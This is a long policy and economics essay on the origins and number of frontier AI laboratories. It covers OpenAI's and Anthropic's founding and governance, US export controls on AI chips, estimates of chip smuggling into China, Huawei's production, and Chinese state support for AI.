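Costs and demand don't explain why anyone built a frontier laboratory before there were customers for one. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which is drawn mostly from exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. That December the founders launched OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

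### The fear of a single controller

Musk's main worry was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world.

The same fear divided the founders in 2017, when they were planning a for-profit company and Musk wanted most of the shares and control at the start. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Greg Brockman, its technology chief, wrote back that one of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might become such a dictator, and saw no sense in creating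 a company that would let Musk become one instead. Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying.

That letter is better evidence of motive than the founding announcement, because sending it put a major donor's money at risk. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had kept quiet about control for that reason.

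China worried the founders too, though apparently less. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit in 2018 and then, at an unspecified date, to a government project. But Musk had already said eight days earlier that a non-profit might no longer be the right form, according to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI (2024) also published in a defence against Musk's lawsuit, so China was an extra argument for a change they were already considering.

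These emails call for some caution. The two sides in a lawsuit chose many of them, and the people who wrote them often wanted something. In 2015, for example, Altman was asking a rich man for help and had good reason to mention Google.

### Why donations were not enough

Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding for OpenAI because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By OpenAI's own count, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk eventually gave under $45 million and other donors combined gave a little over $90 million. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and believed that $10 billion of hardware would be more than enough to build AGI eventually. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla,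 warned Musk that OpenAI was spending cash quickly, could not reach Google's scale, and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research.

The economic account gives a good reason to doubt that the founders' motives matter much. A laboratory that needs billions has to get them from investors, who want a return, and a laboratory that cannot offer one falls behind. The surviving laboratories will therefore behave much like ordinary companies, whatever their founders wanted. When Brockman sought funding for OpenAI, he found some appetite for donating to it and a "very large appetite" for investing in it.

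Anthropic is under the same pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

This reply explains how the laboratories behave now better than why they began. People who mainly wanted money in 2015 would hardly have chosen a non-profit and turned down Musk's suggestion of an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it.

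### What the legal forms limit

OpenAI responded to the shortage of money by creating a capped-profit company, which OpenAI (2019) described as a hybrid of a for-profit and a non-profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

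The cap on investors' returns was too loose to change the behavior of an investor hoping for a fiftyfold return. Korinek and Vipra cite a report that it applied to Microsoft's first $1 billion, so Microsoft could have collected $100 billion before the non-profit received any of the profit on that stake. The non-profit's control of the company was formally a stricter limit, but it proved hard to use. When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and the directors took him back within days.

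Anthropic's founders instead chose a public benefit corporation. They are free to put its mission ahead of profit, but nothing forces them to. Directors of such a company in Delaware weigh shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The form protects directors who give up profit for the mission but doesn't specify how much they should give up. Anthropic therefore lets a trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times'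 *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

In 2024 OpenAI announced that it would become a public benefit corporation too, with the non-profit reduced to a minority stake. The attorneys general of Delaware and California and many outsiders objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* reports that under the new plan the non-profit would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could also remove them.

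| | OpenAI from 2019 | OpenAI since its restructuring | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance profit and mission, under conditions set by the attorneys general | Balance profit and mission |
| Who chooses the board | The non-profit | The non-profit | The trust elects a majority |

The restructuring removed the cap and generally replaced a duty to put the mission first with a duty to balance it against other interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says in its *November update* that the charter and a mostly independent board survived, but that the non-profit lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI has built it. The founders had quarrelled in 2017 over who would govern AGI. Another critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), notes that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's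 now mentions safety explicitly, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

Musk tried to undo the whole change in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the non-profit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had made a binding promise to stay purely non-profit and that the cost of advanced AI had made a commercial structure necessary, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports.

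After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether or why the founders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a different appeal, in a case over xAI's trade secrets. Still, the emails weaken Musk's story, since his own wealth manager registered a for-profit company in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form.

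### More laboratories or fewer?

Disputes over control appear to have increased the number of AI laboratories. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because Google had bought DeepMind. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to get control, and founded xAI in 2023. According to Korinek and Vipra, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they disliked its increasingly commercial direction. Of the four leading laboratories in November 2024, all but Google DeepMind came out of these disputes. Musk might well not have founded xAI if Sutskever and Brockman had accepted his terms, or his later proposal to make OpenAI part of Tesla.

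But new founders don't necessarily mean more firms. If customers' spending and the fixed cost of training determine how many developers can survive, as in the entry formula, Amazon or a start-up with no mission might have taken OpenAI's place had it never existed. Most of the 16 laboratories that had built models better than GPT-4 by late 2024 had no connection to these quarrels.

The founders' fears probably mattered most in the early years, when donors could still cover the cost and the market was too small to attract many investors. Those fears produced an independent competitor sooner than the profit motive would have, and OpenAI's success then showed others that there was a market. The fears help explain who the producers are and when they started, but they are a much weaker explanation for the number of laboratories in 2026, when a developer's survival depends on revenue and compute.

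Fear of a dangerous race could even reduce the number of laboratories. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Anthropic has a similar mission and has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI can say that no rival is close enough or safe enough, because the charter names no outside judge.

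In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the old worry about power "in the hands of the few" but leaves out the promise to stop competing. His remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that this doesn't require many competing providers and that OpenAI could remain a central one.

### Motives as publicity

OpenAI's founders also saw a noble purpose as useful to the company. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and his list of ways to keep it included to "be perceived as" a place that provides public goods. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the founding announcement was to attract talent. Sutskever thought that sharing all of OpenAI's research was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI could stop sharing its science later. *OpenAI Announced*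 (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out, and in that copy OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website no longer has the word "safely".

Still, a mission attracts only people who care about it. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year, and added $100,000 when it heard that DeepMind was preparing counter-offers. Team member Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI's recruits also received shares in Y Combinator, but some of them clearly gave up a lot of money. Whatever Altman's or Musk's motives were, the recruits' motives helped OpenAI enter the market, because a laboratory costs less to start when researchers accept lower pay for a cause.

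### Refusing customers under Chinese control

A company's actions at its own expense are better evidence of its motives than its founders' writing. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any business more than 50% owned by companies based in such a country, wherever the business operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

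Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive expected the decision to block these sales to cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) put the loss at "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company, and Amodei, its chief executive, gave the second during a dispute with the Pentagon, when he had every reason to stress Anthropic's patriotism. Still, the sum was not trivial at the time. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* puts Anthropic's revenue at about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. At that rate, a loss of $200 million a year would have been about 8% of its sales.

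Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse Chinese-owned customers. It mentioned distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. That would justify refusing Alibaba, but not a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore. Anthropic might answer that it cannot check what every subsidiary does with its access, and that a simple rule about ownership is easier to enforce. The company may also have lost less revenue than it seems if chips were short and other customers took the capacity. Or it may have wanted to please the US government, although its later refusal to drop limits on military uses makes that less convincing.

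On balance, Anthropic's decision passes the first of the five tests, because the company cut off customers by nationality and did so before any government ordered it to. The decision is only weak evidence about the number of producers. Customers whom Anthropic turns away still need a model, and some will buy a Chinese one, so the refusal may have helped Chinese laboratories grow.

If Anthropic kept the rule when chips were plentiful and competitors were taking the customers, that would be stronger evidence. Slowing down alone and losing market share would be stronger still, but so far Anthropic has said it would slow down only if others did too. The natural test for founders who say they fear concentrated power is whether they accept limits on their own power. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if Musk would keep working with them.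 Musk feared Hassabis at least as much as they did, but wanted control for himself.

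## American controls on AI chips

Anthropic chose to stop serving Chinese-owned companies, but since 7 October 2022 the US government has required companies to get a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted equipment for making the chips at the same time. It later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage".

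### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by selling China versions that computed just as fast but had slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed from the definition. It began to consider performance density (computing power relative to a chip's size), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries. A companion rule, the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch ones.

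The bureau measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. From October 2023 a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, and so did some weaker ones. Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, which kept it outside the rule. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government required a licence for that chip too in April 2025.

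AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. The bureau restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

A month later the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few limits, most other countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters, or weights, of closed models trained with more than 10^26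 operations, about what 10,000 H100s could do in four months at full speed.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The older limits on China stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau also warned companies that using Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei "risks violating" American rules.

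Legal sales to China then partly resumed. In the summer of 2025 the government allowed H20 exports again, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions, offering case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, remained barred.

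Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere, but it was less clear whether this applied to a company that only used somebody else's chips. Under a rule the bureau issued on 16 November, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between linked sites, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

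The November rule also formally repeals the diffusion framework and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely to let chips through to China. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had backed a bill to give it the power it now claims.

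### Why a seller would not choose these limits

A profit-seeking company sells to whoever pays most, and Chinese buyers have been willing to pay a lot. Smuggled Nvidia chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Nvidia twice designed chips to fall just outside the rules, which suggests that it wanted these customers. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the April 2025 restriction.

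American cloud companies were also willing to rent chips to a Chinese company when the law allowed it. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

Turning down Chinese laboratories would not help Nvidia weaken a competitor, because their business would go to Huawei, its competitor in China. Chips have been scarce, so Nvidia could often sell the same capacity to Americans, but it still lobbied against the diffusion framework. Its vice president for government affairs wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. An industry group that represents many software and AI companies asked the next administration to withdraw the rules.

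American AI developers have more to gain from the controls than chip companies do, because the controls deprive Chinese rivals of compute. In 2025 Anthropic urged the government to keep the diffusion framework and crack down on smuggling. The controls could therefore be protectionism that helps developers at the expense of chip companies, but their timing and scope suggest otherwise. The first rule came out seven weeks before ChatGPT, when developers had little revenue to protect. The November 2026 rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, such as the systems behind online shops and social media. A protectionist government would have restricted that computing first, since Chinese shopping and video apps compete directly with Amazon and Meta.

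### How a state uses a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can get this kind of power over foreigners. Network effects tend to concentrate finance and information around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. American and European governments used it to isolate Iran's banks in 2012.

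The United States is a hub of this kind for AI chips. Nvidia designs them in California, and their production depends on American software and equipment even when the factory is in Taiwan. The United States claims legal authority over foreign-made products that depend on such technology, so the bureau can regulate a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States.

The American government uses licences to control who can buy AI chips, and it learns from the required paperwork who receives them. Under the November 2026 rule, American companies can send chips to the five listed countries without a licence if they file monthly reports naming the recipients, the product and its computing power. Data centres elsewhere must find out whether their customers ultimately have Chinese owners. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes how the diffusion framework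 would have gone further. The framework restricted everyone first and then offered exemptions, which gave the bureau leverage over data-centre companies. To qualify, they had to submit plans to limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains.

This theory combines the economic and political accounts, because economic forces create the hub and political motives determine how a state uses it. It also implies that the target will look for a way around the hub or use a hub of its own. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, and it cut off supplies to the United States in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia sell to China again to restart those supplies.

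### What gets through

Controls affect concentration only if they keep chips out. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two methods. The first estimates how many chips leave legal trade. By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. About half of these come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for error in the allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000.

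In the second method, Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of vendors in China by estimated annual sales per vendor, then adds chips that buyers bring in without a vendor. The median is 700,000. Both methods allow for a small chance of very large totals, which raises the median when Epoch AI averages the two methods.

The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80% and bases its central guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk were fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the three are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch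 AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The smuggled share of China's compute also depends on the total. Epoch AI's estimate of a third implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, which would reduce the smuggled share to just under a quarter if both figures refer to about the same date.

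Small quantities can also matter, depending on who buys them. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny share of a market of millions, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A control meant to deny chips to the Chinese military can therefore fail even when it keeps most chips out of China.

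### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI forecasts the equivalent of 880,000 H100s from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's share would be less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

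Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that production by working out how many chips each source of memory can support. About 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and about 430,000 depend mainly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026, and with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

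Huawei's chips are also harder to improve. Without the best manufacturing equipment, Chinese factories fit about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan does. Huawei can compensate by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which Epoch AI considers the company's most competitive area. But such a system works well only if software keeps most of the data traffic between neighbouring chips.

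Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the chip shortage. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated from it how much electricity the buildings could use, and inferred how many chips they held. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy, but not the chips") reports an estimate of about 113,000 Ascend chips. It also says the cooling implied 286 megawatts once all four buildings were running, compared with 304 from the electrical substation and 230 from the backup generators. These figures are close enough to make a large error unlikely.

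Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.11 million, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) ("Elon Musk's Colossus 2, the world's largest supercomputer, has already overtaken Stargate"). Horinger therefore has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China's share of all AI compute since 2022 is about 14% of America's, so comparing the two sites slightly exaggerates the national gap.

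### China's share without controls

Public figures allow a rough estimate of what 2026 would look like without the controls, starting with China's current share of new compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud") reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million that they rent abroad. That leaves 3.6 million in China. If about 2 million were there at the end of 2025, 1.6 million have arrived since, or less than 7% of what Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026. China's share of all new compute is lower still, because Google and others also make chips.

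Chinese demand limits how far that share would rise. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that America's five hyperscalers would invest $764 billion in 2026 and China's four largest internet companies about $102 billion. The calculation below assumes that a dollar of investment buys the same computing power in both countries once the controls are gone. It also holds American spending and the world's total supply of chips fixed, and keeps other countries' share of compute at its current 18%.

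| Chinese demand without controls | China's share of the two countries' compute | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Investment unchanged at $102 billion | 12% | 10% |
| Investment 50% higher | 17% | 14% |
| Investment doubled | 21% | 17% |
| Chips spread in proportion to data-centre power | 30% | 25% |

The last row uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) ("China sets an astonishing pace in the AI race"), of 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for China and 56 for the United States. This row is close to an upper limit, because much of that capacity serves ordinary websites and business software. The first row is probably too low. Companies that cannot get good chips have less reason to invest, and China's cheap electricity and quick construction would attract more data centres if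 there were chips to fill them. But China's leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would find it hard to pay for twice as much investment.

Without the controls, China could therefore plausibly get about 15% of the world's compute, more than twice its current share. The United States would have about 67%, or four to five times as much as China, compared with about eleven times under the controls. So the controls account for a large part of China's shortage but only a small part of America's dominance. Even if this estimate is too low and China would have a quarter of the world's compute, the United States would have more than half.

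The rules may also affect who owns the chips in other countries. An American cloud company can send chips to Malaysia without a licence if it files its reports, while a Malaysian one has to apply for a licence and wait. The diffusion framework would have given large American companies a similar advantage. Such rules can concentrate ownership even if that isn't their purpose.

### Sales for a fee and delayed enforcement

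The 15% fee on H20 sales is the best evidence that income mattered as well as security, since a government that believed advanced chips were a military threat would hardly be expected to allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue. But the fee would have raised only $2.7 billion on the $18 billion of H20s that China bought before the restriction. A government that mainly wanted income would also have allowed sales of the B300, without a cap on volume.

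The stated purpose of the January 2026 rule is to keep a buyer country's computing power from exceeding America's. This is a concern about relative strength, and limits on chip speed and quantity address it better than a price does. Critics thought the limits were far too loose. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would exceed China's own production until 2028 or 2029. Few H200s have reached China so far, partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases.

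Enforcement was weak for much longer. The Commerce Department promised in early 2025 to replace the diffusion framework but did not do so until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping, and its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

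The delay shows that the government had aims besides security and treated the controls as something to bargain with. It supports the economic account less than it seems to, because two governments decided what Nvidia could sell as part of a truce. The need for rare earths was partly commercial and partly military. Nvidia's lobbying probably also helped to loosen the rules, but the company got only a partial reopening, at a price, and its best chips stayed banned. The government would not have imposed the ban without a political motive.

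### Holding China back or speeding it up

Opponents of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies a reason to build what they would otherwise have bought. Huawei nearly doubled its output of AI chips in 2026 and expected its revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei also moved up the release of its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Its software could improve too. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading laboratories have spent years finding its faults, and Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips may now do this for Huawei.

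Supporters of the controls answer that a captive market is of little use to a company that cannot make enough chips. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027.

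Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling memory and manufacturing equipment prevents Huawei from supplying them. If the aim were only to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, the most effective policy would be to sell China chips but not the equipment to make them, which is close to what Nvidia would like. But China would have more compute in the meantime, and supporters of the controls care most about the next few years.

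It is also unclear how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, so it wanted a domestic industry even when American chips were on offer, though it may have wanted one less strongly before 2022. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 still relied on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so without any controls Huawei might be making more and better chips than it does now, though a smaller share of each chip would be made in China.

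For now, the evidence suggests that the controls are holding China back in chips. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The controls affect where AI chips are more than which countries can build a good model. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead by distilling American models. The controls may also increase the number of chip designers, because Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon are expanding production for a market that Nvidia can no longer freely supply.

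## China's state policy and its commercial laboratories

American export controls help explain why China has so few AI chips, but not why it has laboratories near the frontier. Japan and Germany have no frontier laboratories, even though they can buy Nvidia's best chips with few restrictions.

### A large market behind a barrier

China already had most of what a frontier laboratory needs, except chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* lists millions of science and engineering graduates, spare capacity on the electricity grid and plenty of data. A data centre also costs less to build in China than in the United States, partly because land is cheaper, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some Chinese internet companies were also big enough to fund AI research from their other businesses. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and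 Alibaba's has about 170 million, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* ("Do China's 'six little AI dragons' together earn only 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do?").

Chinese laboratories also save money by distilling American models. But a laboratory in Japan could do the same, so distillation doesn't explain why the laboratories following the American ones are Chinese.

The home market matters more. China's largest cloud companies earn 90–95% of their revenue there, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, and they face little American competition. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, and companies must pass a government review before launching a generative AI service in China, as Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. Beijing had long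 since blocked Google and Facebook, which gave Chinese internet companies room to grow. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts the protected market as a structural advantage, because enough demand lets companies cut costs and pay for research.

In the entry formula, a barrier like this one makes room for an extra producer. Political decisions on both sides created much of the barrier, so the market behind it isn't a purely economic advantage. But the market's size comes from China's population and its internet industry. The same barrier around Denmark would have kept out foreign chatbots without producing a good domestic one.

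### State money goes mostly to chips

The Chinese government named AI a strategic technology in 2017. Since about 2025 it has set up national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The government used state capital in a similar way to build its solar panel and electric car industries. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. ChinaTalk suggests the policy probably caused this, because money came in faster than the industry could use it.

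State funds and similar bodies supplied about 25% of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026, according to Rhodium Group estimates reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026) ("Seven leading Chinese AI developers reach $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue"). The estimates for chips and servers are higher, with state-backed investors supplying 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%.

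The laboratories themselves depend more on private investors. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan, or roughly $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Logan Wright of Rhodium Group thinks the government is unlikely to fund frontier laboratories directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* ("Chinese AI gains customers, but the Americans show how to commercialise the technology"). DeepSeek may be an exception. An investment executive named state-backed funds and the national social security fund among the potential investors in its first outside funding round, according to a Caixin story that Global Neighbours reposted.

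The state also helps as a customer. In 2025 Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. These customers included government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The work had a gross margin of almost 49%, far higher than the margin on selling online access to its models. But each installation needed its own delivery and maintenance, so costs rose with sales, and Zhipu cut the business to 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Public buyers probably helped Zhipu survive until it had a larger private market, though 张 doesn't give their share of the total.

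It is less clear whether the chip industry still needs state money. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese demand for AI computing rose 417% while supply rose 128%, according to a state-backed research academy cited by Caixin Global. With demand growing so much faster than supply, a chip factory has little need for investors motivated by patriotism. State money probably mattered more when Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips and Chinese chipmakers had few customers.

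### Telling companies not to buy the better chip

China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is the clearest test of its motives, because the chip was better than anything Chinese companies could make. Beijing gave companies its guidance privately, so most of the evidence comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

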